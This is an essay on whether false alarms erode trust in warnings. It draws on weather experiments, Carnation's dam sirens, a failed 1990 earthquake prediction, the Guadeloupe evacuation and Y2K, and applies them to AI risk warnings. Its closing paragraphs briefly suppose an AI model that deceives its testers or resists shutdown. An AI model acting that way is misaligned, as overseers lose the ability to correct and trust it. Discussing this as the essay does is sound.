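Experiments avoid many of these problems because the researcher decides who gets the false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to manage a town's roads in winter. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details. He recruited 388 students and analysed the results of 354. On each of 60 nights, a player could spend $1,000 of play money to salt the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the roads froze. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent, the cost-loss ratio.

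Most players saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. Depending on the player's group, the computer recommended salting the roads when the chance of freezing reached 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent. A higher threshold produced fewer false alarms but missed more of the 18 nights when the roads froze. Half of the groups with advice also saw the probability of freezing.

| Computer advised salt at | False-alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and probability |
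|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 of 18 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 of 18 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 of 18 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 of 18 | $1,042 | $997 |

The costs are averages based on the chance of freezing each night, so they measure the quality of the players' decisions, not their luck. Players who saw only the temperature forecast also averaged $1,084. So when 68 percent of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, the advice did not lower the average cost for players who received it without a probability, even though it never missed a freezing night.

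Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, from 2.33 to 2.76 on a six-point scale, a little under half a standard deviation. Compliance rose and then fell. LeClerc measured it by how much more often players made the recommended choice than players without advice would have. The figure was 5 percent for the computer with the most false alarms, 16 and 17 percent for the two in the middle, and zero for the one with the fewest, even though players said they trusted that one most. LeClerc suspected that its misses were to blame. The computer gave no warning on nights with a 30 percent chance of freezing, when salting was well worth the money.

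Roulston and Smith had suggested that a forecaster whose audience is intolerant of false alarms should hold back warnings until fairly sure. LeClerc tested that idea by comparing 20 and 30 percent thresholds for players who saw only advice. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms made no significant difference to their decisions, trust or compliance. Showing the probability to players with the 20 percent threshold lowered their average cost by about $59 a night and raised their compliance figure from 11 to 20 percent. Trust also rose, but not by enough to rule out chance.

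The comparison was not an entirely fair test of the first method, because raising the threshold reduced the false-alarm ratio only from 64 to 60 percent. A much larger reduction might have helped more, provided it came from better forecasts and not from failing to warn about real risks. The benefit of stating probabilities is more convincing because it appeared at all four thresholds and Bolton and Katok found something similar in their game.

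### A longer look at false alarms and misses

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) describes a larger online experiment with 2,000 people in the UK. Each player went through ten seasons and could lose 500 points, worth £5, if a season brought extreme weather. The forecast always gave a probability, with a warning if the chance of extreme weather was 60 percent or higher. Players then stated the most they would pay for full protection. This let the researchers detect a partial loss of response, which a yes-or-no choice would have hidden.

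One group received accurate forecasts, another received too many warnings, and a third received too few. The players could judge the quality of their forecasts only by experience. Over the first nine seasons, about 58 percent of the warnings were false in the group with too many, against about 25 percent in the accurate group. In the tenth season everyone received an accurate forecast. After a warning, players used to false alarms offered an average of 305 points for protection, compared with 330 among players used to accurate forecasts, a drop of about 8 percent, or a fifth of a standard deviation.

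The false alarms would have justified a bigger drop. In the group with too many warnings, forecasts with a warning put the chance of an extreme season at about 70 percent on average, but the true chance was about 43 percent. A player who knew this and cared only about average winnings would have cut the offer by almost 40 percent. Players couldn't have worked out the true chance precisely from nine seasons, but they seem to have kept more trust in the warnings than the villagers in the fable did.

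However, the effect did not fade, as false alarms in the first three seasons reduced the final offer about as much as those in the last three. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues concluded that people do not regain lost trust in warnings. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a game that took about ten minutes, but the result does suggest that early false alarms can matter for longer than one might hope.

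Misses had the opposite effect. Players used to them offered more for protection, both after a warning (349 points) and without one (202 points, against 170 in the accurate group). They seem to have decided that the forecasts understated the danger. This conflicts with Ripberger's survey, in which people who perceived more misses were less inclined to respond. The results may differ because misses in the game showed players that extreme seasons were more common than the forecasts implied, while survey respondents may mainly have seen misses as a sign that the Weather Service was incompetent.

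In all three groups, players offered more when the stated probability was higher, and the probability generally mattered more than the history of errors. Every player saw probabilities, so the experiment cannot show how much worse the cry-wolf effect would have been without them. It does show that people can discount a source's warnings and still pay attention to the probabilities it gives.

### The dam sirens in Carnation

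The loss of response seems to have been far more complete in Carnation, a town of about 2,200 people in Washington State. It lies downstream of the Tolt Dam, which supplies water to Seattle but not to Carnation. For decades, sirens in the town sounded a test every Wednesday at noon, and children learned to head for higher ground if they heard one at any other time.

On 28 July 2020, sirens sounded in Carnation, Washington, and a recorded voice falsely announced that the Tolt dam had failed. Most of the town evacuated, according to KUOW's *Multiple false alarms warning of a dam failure*, and cars soon jammed the roads. The operators took 38 minutes to silence the sirens. Carnation had eight false alarms in four years, which the City of Seattle's *Independent Review of the Tolt Early Warning System and Dam Safety* (2025) traced to many causes, including computer problems, water in the equipment,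 a short circuit and human error.

Jim Ribail, the town's mayor, said that he went to the evacuation hill during three of the false alarms "and no one showed up". He told the Snoqualmie Valley Record, in *A Tolt Dam failure is unlikely, but not impossible* (2025), that people had stopped evacuating. Collienne Becker, a resident who had stood in her driveway in 2020 expecting to die, told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Another resident said in KIRO 7's *Carnation residents call for Seattle Public Utilities accountability after false evacuation alarms* that people sat at home and waited.

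This evidence is testimony rather than a count. The hill is for people on foot, and those with cars are supposed to drive out of town, so an empty hill does not prove that everyone stayed at home. Ribail was also pressing Seattle to fix the sirens, and Seattle later agreed to pay Carnation $500,000 in damages. But the review Seattle commissioned also found that residents, officials and some of Seattle's staff had lost confidence in the sirens. The federal regulator concluded in 2024 that the frequent tests and false alarms had become "detrimental instead of beneficial to public safety".

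The residents who waited may have been making a reasonable choice. The review put the dam's chance of failing at about 1 in 10,000 a year, and the sirens gave about two false alarms a year. At those rates, only about one alarm in 20,000 would be real. A flood would take at least an hour and a half to reach the town, so ten minutes of checking would leave most of that time to evacuate. But checking may take much longer. In 2020, Carnation's officials could not tell for some time whether the dam was failing.

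The response to Carnation's dam sirens collapsed, while people in the southeastern states kept taking shelter from tornadoes even though most of their warnings were false too. Part of the reason may be that a false tornado warning usually follows a real storm, whereas a short circuit can set off a siren whatever the state of the dam. In that respect the sirens were more like the boy in the fable, who shouted whether or not there was a wolf.

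Seattle turned off Carnation's dam sirens in spring 2024. It reconnected them in November 2025 at the town's request, with one audible test a year instead of one a week. Residents had lost faith in the sirens but were still afraid of the dam. While the sirens were off, residents asked why, and some worried about it at night.

### How far this carries over to warnings about AI

Weather warnings are frequent, local and quick to check, whereas warnings about AI catastrophe are rare and global, and may take decades to resolve. Lim told Nautilus that the tornado findings might be a poor guide to how people would respond to an unprecedented dam breach. They are an even poorer guide to how a government would respond to a warning about a technology.

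One reason the tornado studies could understate the problem for AI is that the precautions may demand much more. Sheltering from a tornado takes minutes, so it can be worthwhile even for people who have lost a good deal of faith in the forecast. Slowing the development of AI could lose a country a great deal of money and, in its leaders' eyes, its lead over rivals, so even a small loss of trust may be enough to stop them acting. But the studies could also overstate the problem. Players who salted dry roads had wasted their money, and the people of Carnation had fled unnecessarily. Few people have yet given up anything because of a warning about AI, so they have less reason to resent one that fails.

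Slow feedback is another difficulty. Wiczorek and Meyer asked 80 students to pick out faulty products with help from an automated adviser. One version of the adviser was right 90 percent of the time, more often than the students were, but they relied on it too little. They trusted and used it more when they learned after each decision whether they had been right. Someone who hears a warning about AI in 2026 may not get such feedback until the 2040s, and until then will have to judge the speaker by reputation, manner, or what friends think.

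A closer comparison may be the false alert sent to phones across Hawaii on 13 January 2018, which warned of an incoming ballistic missile and said this was not a drill. The authorities took 38 minutes to send a correction. In a later survey described in Nautilus, at least one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time.

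## What happens after a dated prediction of disaster fails

An AI timeline names a year that critics can wait for, whereas storm warnings are so frequent that few people remember the date of any one of them. The timeline is more like a single public prediction, and one of the best-documented failures of that kind is the prediction that an earthquake would strike the middle of the United States in December 1990.

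### The earthquake due on 3 December 1990

Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, predicted a 50 percent chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 near New Madrid, Missouri, on 2 or 3 December 1990, give or take two days. Three huge earthquakes had struck the area in the winter of 1811–12, and Browning thought that a strong tidal pull on the Earth's crust could set off a fault already under stress. The chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake there in any particular two days was about 1 in 60,000, according to a US Geological Survey history of the affair, *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993). Similar tides, slightly stronger in 1964 and slightly weaker in 1982, had passed without a significant earthquake.

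Many people trusted Browning because they thought he had correctly predicted an earthquake before. Indiana University Media School's *How the media covered the "earthquake"* traces the story in Memphis to a newspaper item of November 1989, which introduced him as a scientist who had correctly predicted the San Francisco earthquake a month earlier. On a tape of his talk, he said only that there would probably be several earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more around the world at about that time, and about two of that size happen every week.

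Browning's most useful supporter was David Stewart, a geophysicist who ran an earthquake centre at Southeast Missouri State University. In June 1990 Stewart sent seismologists and officials a 13-page memo vouching for Browning's record. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch used it for an article headed "Quake Prediction Taken Seriously", and newspapers across the region repeated the story. Reporters did not reveal until late October that in the 1970s Stewart had also promoted a psychic's prediction of an earthquake in North Carolina.

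Nearly all seismologists rejected Browning's prediction, but many did not want to dignify it with a reply. In May the body that coordinates earthquake planning for the central states asked a national panel of experts to evaluate it. The panel at first thought the prediction too weak to bother with, and did not publish its detailed rebuttal until 18 October. By then an ordinary magnitude 4.7 earthquake in September had frightened people across the region. *Districts Take Precautions for Predicted Midwest Temblor* (Flax, 1990), a report for Education Week, had already found schools in at least five communities planning to close. It also quoted the Arkansas education department, which told schools that the prediction was invalid but that this was "no reason to be complacent". The advice was sensible, since the region does have earthquakes, but Spence and colleagues think many people took such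 statements from scientists and officials to mean that Browning might be right.

School closures kept spreading after the rebuttal, partly because many schools' state funding depended on attendance and they expected families to keep their children at home. In Missouri alone, up to 40,000 pupils were absent on 3 December. Homeowners in the state spent nearly $22 million to add earthquake cover to their insurance. One family from Marked Tree, Arkansas, fled to Nashville, and their house burned down while they were away.

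New Madrid, a town of about 3,300 people, filled with tourists, preachers and more than 30 satellite trucks. A local restaurant sold quakeburgers. No earthquake came, and by midday on the 4th nearly all the reporters had gone.

Browning had hedged, so the quiet day by itself was fairly weak evidence against him. Suppose a listener thought his method was equally likely to work as he said or to be worthless. Even if it worked, the earthquake would fail to come half the time, so the listener's trust should have fallen only from 50 to 33 percent. But Browning had also given Tokyo a better than even chance of a great earthquake on the same date, and a fault in California a slightly less than even chance. Stewart's memo gave the chance of at least one of the three as 87 percent. None of them happened, which should have lowered trust to about 12 percent. According to the memo, Browning was also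 "virtually 100% certain" of a major earthquake somewhere in a wide band of northern latitudes, so he could not blame bad luck when that prediction failed too. From 25 November to 10 December, no earthquake of even magnitude 6 struck anywhere on Earth, although a period of that length usually has about five.

### What people thought afterwards

L. Erwin Atwood and Ann Marie Major surveyed the same people more than once for their 1998 paper *Exploring the "Cry Wolf" Hypothesis*. After a predicted earthquake did not happen, 46.7 percent said they would pay less attention to a future earthquake prediction and 16.7 percent said they would pay more, according to *Annotated Bibliography for Public Risk Communication* (Mileti, Bandy and colleagues, 2006). Atwood and Major concluded that there had been a false-alarm effect, and that the news media had contributed substantially to it but escaped the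 blame.

This is a much clearer loss of attention than most of the tornado surveys found, but the 46.7 percent were not obviously making a mistake. Seismologists had no reliable way to predict earthquakes and thought an earthquake might be decades away, so it was reasonable to learn to pay less attention to the next person who named a date. It would be harmful if people also stopped preparing for earthquakes or ignored a sound official warning, but a question about attention to future predictions does not measure either.

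Major and Atwood (1997), in *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, found that after the prediction failed, some people rated the news reports about it as less believable than before, some rated them as more believable, and others did not change their minds. Major and Atwood suggest that people under threat may hold comforting illusions that help them cope, which could explain why some came to believe the reports more.

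The evidence on preparedness is thinner. One large insurer had about 2,000 applications a day for earthquake cover in Missouri before 3 December and about 50 a day afterwards. Most people who wanted cover because of the prediction had presumably bought it by then, which could explain the drop. Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *December 3, 1990* credits Browning with making the region more aware of earthquakes and better prepared for them. The dean of Stewart's college said much the same about Stewart, who had by then resigned as head of the earthquake centre. Neither judgement is based on measurements of what households did in later years.

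Los Angeles residents heard three earthquake warnings in 1976. In February, scientists announced that the ground in part of southern California had risen, perhaps a sign of strain before an earthquake. In April, another scientist, James Whitcomb, said that a damaging earthquake might come within a year. Late in the year, Henry Minturn, who falsely claimed scientific credentials, predicted one for 20 December. No such earthquake came, and Whitcomb withdrew his forecast the same month, four months before it was due to expire.

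Turner, Nigg and colleagues (1980), in *Community Response to Earthquake Threat in Southern California*, surveyed residents repeatedly from early 1977 to the end of 1978. At the start, 43 percent expected a damaging earthquake within a year. That share fell by the summer and then levelled off, whereas a growing false-alarm effect should have kept lowering it. Among 348 people questioned at both the start and the end, the share who thought scientists could already predict earthquakes at least somewhat accurately rose from about 45 to 58 percent. Turner and colleagues concluded that there was probably no such effect.

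The same 348 people did become less willing to hear uncertain forecasts. The share who thought that scientists should be definitely sure before releasing a prediction, or should not release it at all, rose from about 29 to 41 percent. Apparently, people can keep trusting experts and still want them to say less. The study also has a serious gap, because the first survey took place after Minturn's date had passed and would have missed any immediate loss of trust.

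Many people also misunderstood Whitcomb's forecast, in a way that should worry anyone who publishes an AI timeline. He had said that the earthquake could come at any time in the next twelve months, but they thought he meant it would come in April 1977, at the end of the period. They treated that month as a deadline and the months before it as a time to wait, when the earthquake could have come in any of them.

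### Climate predictions that ran out

People also tended to omit Browning's 50 percent odds as they spread his prediction. A newspaper advertisement for a video of him said that he was "now projecting a major earthquake" and left out the odds. Rode and Fischbeck (2021) looked for a similar pattern in predictions of climate catastrophe in *Apocalypse now?*. They collected 79 predictions made since the first Earth Day in 1970, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary of their work. The dates of 48 (61 percent) had passed by the end of 2020, and all 48 predictions had been wrong. Fischbeck complained that many had included no uncertainty about the date.

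Rode and Fischbeck found that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists did, and that predictions that mentioned it had a smaller presence online. They infer that the media may be biased more against uncertainty than against science. But scientists may get less attention simply because they are less famous than the politicians and campaigners who also make such predictions. If so, a famous speaker who added a caveat might lose little attention.

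Rode and Fischbeck also argue that when climate scientists try to appear unanimous, they may make the danger seem more serious but damage their own credibility. Rode advises forecasters to earn trust with small, short-range predictions before asking anyone to believe a big one. Both ideas are plausible, but a count of failed predictions does not show that anyone stopped believing climate scientists as a result. The study does support a narrower claim, that the predictions that reach the most people tend to be the ones that leave the speaker no excuse when the date passes.

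### The evacuation of Guadeloupe

Experts could disown Browning as an outsider, but the 1976 alarm on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe came from scientists with good reason to worry, and the government acted on it. The volcano La Soufrière exploded on 8 July after about a year of increasing earthquakes. By August it was producing more than 1,500 earthquakes a day, about 200 times the usual number, according to *The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)* (Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues, 1983).

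Beauducel (2008) recounts that about 25,000 people left voluntarily in July. On 15 August the prefect, the French government's representative on the island, ordered the evacuation of all 73,000 people in the area. Scientists disagreed about the danger, so he turned to an international committee, which met in November and advised letting people return. They began returning on 1 December, although the volcano was still active and exploded ten more times by the following March. The great eruption never came, and Feuillard and colleagues called the episode a "still-born" eruption because the magma never reached the surface. They counted 26 major explosions in all, which were driven by steam.

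Experts have mostly been lenient about the decision to evacuate. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, report that later opinion judged the evacuation justified, although they mistakenly place it on Saint Vincent, which has a volcano of the same name. They contrast this judgment with the lasting criticism that followed failures to warn of eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia in 1985, at Ontake in Japan in 2014, where 63 people died, and at Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019, where 22 died. If people judge warnings this way, a scientist worried about her reputation has more reason to give a warning than to stay silent.

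The comparison is not quite fair, because all three of those eruptions killed people. Failing to warn of an eruption attracts little criticism when nobody is near the volcano. The people evacuated in Guadeloupe also seem to have disagreed with the experts. More than 30 years later, Beauducel told a scientific meeting that the population still felt the evacuation had been unnecessary, and that regaining its confidence was one of the volcano observatory's priorities. This is one scientist's account and not a survey, but he had little reason to exaggerate the public's distrust of his colleagues.

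On nearby Montserrat, a warning that could have been dismissed as a failure in 1996 came true about a year later. After scientists warned of an eruption in 1995, the authorities evacuated the capital, Plymouth, three times. The last evacuation began in April 1996 and lasted for months. Los Angeles Times' *Volcanoes* reported on the dispute that summer, when the major eruption had still not come. In June 1997 the volcano killed at least ten people, and in August it virtually destroyed Plymouth, according to Discover.

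### Who paid for the failure

When a prediction fails, people seem to blame whoever endorsed it. Stewart resigned as director soon after the date passed, while the national panel had at least publicly rejected the prediction beforehand. In Guadeloupe, scientists had advised the evacuation and the state had ordered it, so people distrusted the observatory that would have to give the next warning. Official support makes people more likely to act, but it also puts the institution's credibility at risk along with the forecaster's. This risk matters for AI because the people giving dates are often respected researchers, whom the rest of their field cannot easily disown.

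A danger that remains plausible gives people a reason to keep preparing, but it does not necessarily protect the reputation of those who gave the warning. After Browning's date passed, the New Madrid zone still had about an even chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more within 15 to 30 years. Los Angeles residents knew they lived in earthquake country regardless of what Minturn said. In Guadeloupe, the volcano was exploding while people moved back, yet many of them concluded that they should never have had to leave.

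The disruption caused by the precautions may explain some of this. A Missouri family that had bought earthquake insurance still had it on 4 December, and most children had missed no more than three days of school. Families in Guadeloupe had been kept from their homes for three and a half months. The cases differ in too many other ways to show how much of the resentment came from the disruption, but it very likely contributed.

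Ardid and colleagues show that a forecast can be useful despite many false alarms if the precautions are cheap. They tested a computer forecast on past records from the Ontake volcano, where the main precaution would have been to close the summit paths temporarily. The forecast would have raised 40 false alarms, but they estimate that acting on it would have cut losses by about 90 percent. Their calculation assumes that people obey every alert, regardless of how many earlier ones were false.

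## Y2K and the problem of disasters that were prevented

People who prepared for the earthquake Browning predicted could not have prevented it. Y2K, or the millennium bug, was different because the people who heard the warning could remove the danger by repairing their computers. They spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People have disagreed ever since about whether the repairs were the reason.

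### A year stored as two digits

Computer memory was once so expensive that programmers stored only the last two digits of a year, and most expected someone to replace their programs before the century ended. A pensions program might work out a person's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For a woman born in 1930, it would calculate 99 − 30 = 69 in 1999 and pay her pension. In 2000 it would calculate 00 − 30 = −30, treat her as too young, and stop paying.

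Programs that handled future dates would fail before 2000. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, was working for a bank in 1986 when his manager noticed that its new accounting software used two-digit years. Anderson (1999) writes in *The Millennium Bug* that the software would stop handling 180-day deposits 180 days before the new century, then 90-day deposits, and finally current accounts. The bank's leaders were furious when the manager objected, and the manager soon resigned. The bank later spent a fortune fixing the problem.

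The repair was simple in principle. Programmers had to find every two-digit year and put 19 or 20 in front of it, as The New York Review of Books explained, but the dates could be almost anywhere in a program. People also worried about embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts, medical devices and factory controls. Such equipment contained about 50 billion microchips worldwide, and nobody knew how many depended on the date.

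### From one article to government programmes

Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer specialist, noticed the Y2K problem in 1977 as a new operator at IBM. His manager laughed and asked how old he was, according to Time's *The History And The Hype*. In 1993 de Jager published "Doomsday 2000" in the trade paper Computerworld, comparing his profession to a driver who sees a crash coming too late to avoid it. By 1997 he was making the warning conditional, writing in *You've got to be Kidding!* (de Jager, 1997) that all computer programs everywhere would go on strike on 1 January 2000 "unless they are fixed".

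Governments were slow to respond and then moved quickly. Congress held its first hearing on Y2K in April 1996. In May 1997 only 21 percent of the most important computer systems in the main US federal departments were ready, but by December 1999 99.9 percent were, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress. President Clinton set up a council in February 1998 to direct the work, and Britain and Australia had similar programmes.

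The usual estimate of US spending, about $100 billion, comes from *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a study for the US Commerce Department. The world total is much less certain. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, attributes the often-repeated figure of $500 billion to a Newsweek journalist and also cites a market research firm's estimate of $320 billion. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under the United Nations with World Bank money, put private spending alone at $200 billion.

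### What failed in January 2000

The Pentagon could not process data from one of its intelligence satellite systems and did not get it fully working again until 3 January. A system that warns airports of dangerous changes in the wind failed at eight US sites for about two hours, which could have mattered in bad weather. Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people, received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. Nextgov's *Y2K global glitch list complete* (2000) mentions minor problems at two nuclear reactors in Spain. The Senate committee also listed a court in Bari, Italy, where a computer erased the 1999 data, and 800 slot machines in Delaware that shut down because they read the year as 1900. The committee had not verified every case, but it found none that caused serious disruption.

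The full list of incidents was certainly longer. The committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had found many. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, thought people abroad were embarrassed, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. An embarrassed country could hide a failed payroll run but not a national blackout, so the unreported faults were probably small.

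### The case that most of the work was unnecessary

The Australian economist John Quiggin had doubted the scare in print before 2000. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argued that most of the money spent on the problem was wasted, and his main evidence came from places that had done little. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only its critical systems. In November 1999 a British group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did most of the schools and small businesses that had made no preparations.

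Other forecasts for foreign countries were just as wrong. In January 1999, The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* reported that half of Japan's companies were expected to have an essential system fail. Australia's Treasury was puzzled at the time that anyone rated Japan and Germany as high risks, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

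Quiggin's alternative was "fix on failure", which means leaving most systems alone and repairing the ones that break. He thought the evidence for it was clear by mid-1999. Gartner, a consulting firm, had expected 35 percent of Y2K failures to happen during 1999, as programs began to handle dates in 2000, but no critical system failed that year. He concluded that the best estimate for critical failures in 2000 was zero. That was too confident, because owners had presumably started by repairing the systems that would fail earliest. But a year without serious trouble was a good reason to doubt forecasts of collapse.

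He also explained why so few managers took his advice. A manager who fixed systems only after they failed would save the organisation some money if all went well, but might be blamed or sued if anything broke. Repairing everything carried almost no personal risk, because if nothing happened the manager could credit the repairs.

Anderson's evidence is harder to dismiss, since he published it three weeks before the new year and had once been worried himself. In 1996 he had bought a secluded house with a well and a wood-fired stove, partly because of the bug. He then served on the committee that checked systems across Cambridge University's more than 150 departments, colleges and institutes. He reported that none of the bugs found by then would have seriously affected the university, even if everyone had ignored them until January. If an electronic door system failed, for example, someone could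 fit an ordinary lock in half an hour.

### The case that the repairs worked

Anderson's survey also gave the other side one of its best arguments. Some of the university's expensive equipment, including scanners, would have failed without new software, which the makers supplied in time. When a software company repairs a product, even customers who have never thought about Y2K can receive the repair, so a small firm with no Y2K programme was not necessarily running unrepaired software.

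Countries that started late could also use the work of those that started early. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reported that repairing a line of business code had cost $1 to $2 in 1996 but later cost a few cents, because automatic tools had improved. Early starters had also learned which embedded chips mattered, so latecomers did not have to repeat all the testing.

The Center used this fall in repair costs to explain why countries had spent such different amounts with similar results. After adjusting for the number of automated systems, its spending index ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden, a 159-fold gap. If "a few cents" means three, the cost per line had fallen by a factor of 33 to 67. Cheaper repairs could account for much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

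Quiggin replied that if Italy could use other countries' work, Australia should have done the same. That is a good argument against much of Australia's spending, but not every country could have done so, because someone had to develop the tools and test the chips first.

John Koskinen, who ran the US programme, said in an interview published by the Co-Intelligence Institute that developing countries had escaped partly because they relied less on computers. This is plausible for a country with few computers, but Quiggin called it absurd for Italy. He also said that countries with older computers should have suffered more from the bug, since it was most common in old programs.

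Tests before 2000 found many faults. According to Prospect's *The year 2000 bomb*, a consultancy tested 4,000 popular software packages and found that 64.2 percent could produce "non-compliant results". But that category included both programs that would not work after 1999 and programs that made an occasional mistake, and consultancies made money from Y2K work. Quiggin (2005), in *Mini Y2K on the way*, dismissed such test results as anecdotes because countries that did almost nothing were unaffected. That goes too far, since the faults could have been real and common without being serious.

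Better testing of embedded chips supported the sceptics. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001 percent, according to the Senate committee. Out of 50 billion chips, at least a billion would fail at the earlier rate and about 500,000 at the later one.

The committee still concluded that the effort was justified and the spending necessary. It was hardly neutral, since it had spent nearly two years urging people to make the repairs. It also relied on what it had learned in 1998 and early 1999, when the risk looked worse. That evidence can show that acting was reasonable at the time, but not that disaster would have followed if nobody had acted.

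Anderson's forecast shows how reasonable people could have supported the repair work without being sure of disaster. In July 1998 he estimated a 5 percent chance of serious disruption across Britain and a 20 percent chance that the bug would do no measurable damage to the economy. The second outcome came closest to what happened, but it was still reasonable to worry about the first. A small chance of disaster does not justify unlimited spending, however. Spending $100 billion on repairs to remove a 5 percent chance of disaster is worthwhile only if the disaster would cost more than $2 trillion.

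### How to tell a prevented disaster from a false alarm

The preparedness paradox can occur when a levee keeps a town dry for thirty years. People may conclude that the town does not flood, and they may then build more houses behind the levee.

A **self-defeating prophecy** is a prediction that leads people to prevent what it predicts. In the Bible, the prophet Jonah warns the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. They repent, God spares the city, and Jonah is angry. He had tried to avoid delivering the warning because he expected God to relent.

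De Jager's warning may have been a prophecy of this kind. He had said what would happen "unless" people fixed their computers, and most large organisations in the countries that took him seriously did fix them. The quiet new year therefore could not show whether he had been right about what would have happened otherwise.

Anyone who claims that a disaster was prevented should be able to point to similar cases where nobody intervened, faults recorded before they were fixed, and a known way for those faults to cause serious harm.

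Untreated cases are the most useful for judging whether prevention was needed, provided they really are untreated and resemble the rest. In January 2000, some shops that had not installed a free upgrade to their payment software charged customers twice. Most of the misdated Medicare claims came from health care providers that had not upgraded their systems. These cases show that the fault was real and that leaving it unfixed caused some trouble, though not much. Italy is a weaker comparison because it did work on its critical systems, but its experience is evidence that a country could safely skip most of the other repairs.

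Recorded faults show that something would have gone wrong, but not how much it would have mattered. An engineer replying to Quiggin in *Y2K*, a blog post for the 25th anniversary, recalled finding bugs in software used by laboratories that tested samples from millions of patients in Queensland. He thought many patients could have had serious problems if all of a laboratory's blood-testing instruments had failed at once, because some tests were urgent and the samples would spoil.

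Whether a failure causes harm depends on how quickly people can notice it and work around it. Another reader, who had worked on Y2K repairs, suspected that Australia's welfare payments would have failed without them, but thought the problem would probably have been corrected within hours or days. Many embedded chips could do little harm even if they failed. The International Y2K Cooperation Center found that when such a chip "failed", operators often got incorrect information, but the power or telephone service continued.

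| | Untreated cases | Recorded faults | Path to serious harm | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms and schools | Many, with little trouble | Wrong dates, double charges | Short-lived; staff could work by hand | Mostly a false alarm |
| Embedded chips | Some, with little trouble | Very few in late tests | Usually ended at a wrong date | Mostly a false alarm |
| Large banking and benefits systems | No good comparison | Many, found before 2000 | Clear, through missed payments and lost accounts | Some real harm prevented, amount unknown |

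Quiggin would agree with some of this, since he supported a vigorous effort to repair systems that organisations could not do without. He objected to checking everything else, down to the microwave ovens. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the money was spent on each. He complained that Australia, after spending an estimated A$12 billion, published a 17-page report that did not attempt to compare costs and benefits.

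### What became of the people who gave the warning

On 6 January 2000, Rankin (2000) noted in the New Zealand column *Rankin On Thursday* that some people were already calling the bug a conspiracy by computer consultants. The belief was still around in 2017, when Martyn Thomas, who had managed Y2K work for a large accountancy firm, gave a public lecture called *What Really Happened in Y2K?* The lecture's announcement mentioned a widespread belief that "rapacious consultants" had invented the bug to make money.

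The careers of the people who warned about Y2K do not seem to have suffered much. Thomas gave his lecture as a professor at Gresham College in London, and in 2009 de Jager received an award for helping to avert the problem from the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival. Two careers are not much evidence, and the award came from a group already sympathetic to warnings.

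Anderson found that journalists gave his early warnings massive coverage but thought his later reassurance boring. A careful expert may therefore be remembered for a fear he has publicly given up. The sceptics did not gain much from being right either. Quiggin, one of them, described the result in his anniversary post as "vindication, but no credit". He thought that hardly anyone on either side had changed their mind and that the public was confused, though he cited no poll.

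Y2K may have made things harder for people who warned about other dangers. In *An echo of Y2K*, Quiggin (2009) observed that climate sceptics had mostly gone along with the Y2K scare, but began using it as an argument as soon as the new year had passed quietly. He dated one Australian think tank's first commentary of this kind to 15 January 2000. Critics of AI warnings now use Y2K in much the same way. But people who already reject a warning will use any example available, so their use of Y2K does not show that it persuades anyone else.

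No poll or study appears to have measured whether Y2K made people trust later warnings less. People often cite the case as proof that a false alarm destroys credibility, or that the public is ungrateful for prevention, but neither claim is based on measurement.

### How far the case carries over to AI

Y2K was about as easy a case for proving prevention as there could be, yet people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster. Everyone knew the date in advance. Engineers could set the clock on a test computer to 2000, watch what broke, repair it and run the test again. Officials could report that 99.9 percent of important systems were ready because they broadly agreed on what "ready" meant.

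AI safety work has none of these advantages to the same degree. Nobody can set a clock forward to see how a future AI system will behave when it is more capable than the people checking it. There is no agreed repair, and no agreed standard for determining what share of AI systems is safe. Y2K also ended quickly, and the Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, whereas each new AI model may bring back a danger that developers had dealt with in the last one.

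The requirement for recorded faults is the part of the test that AI developers can most easily meet. If a model deceives its testers, they can record what it did, change its training and test it again. It is much harder to show how that fault would lead to a catastrophe, because the path has many steps and experts disagree about most of them. Comparison cases may exist for lesser harms, such as when one company releases a model without a safeguard that another company uses, but not for a disaster that would affect all of humanity.

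Suppose a company trains a model not to resist being shut down, and the model never resists. The training may have prevented a disaster, or the model might never have resisted even without it. The company could learn more by testing a copy without the training, but bad behavior in a test would not show what that copy would have done in real use.

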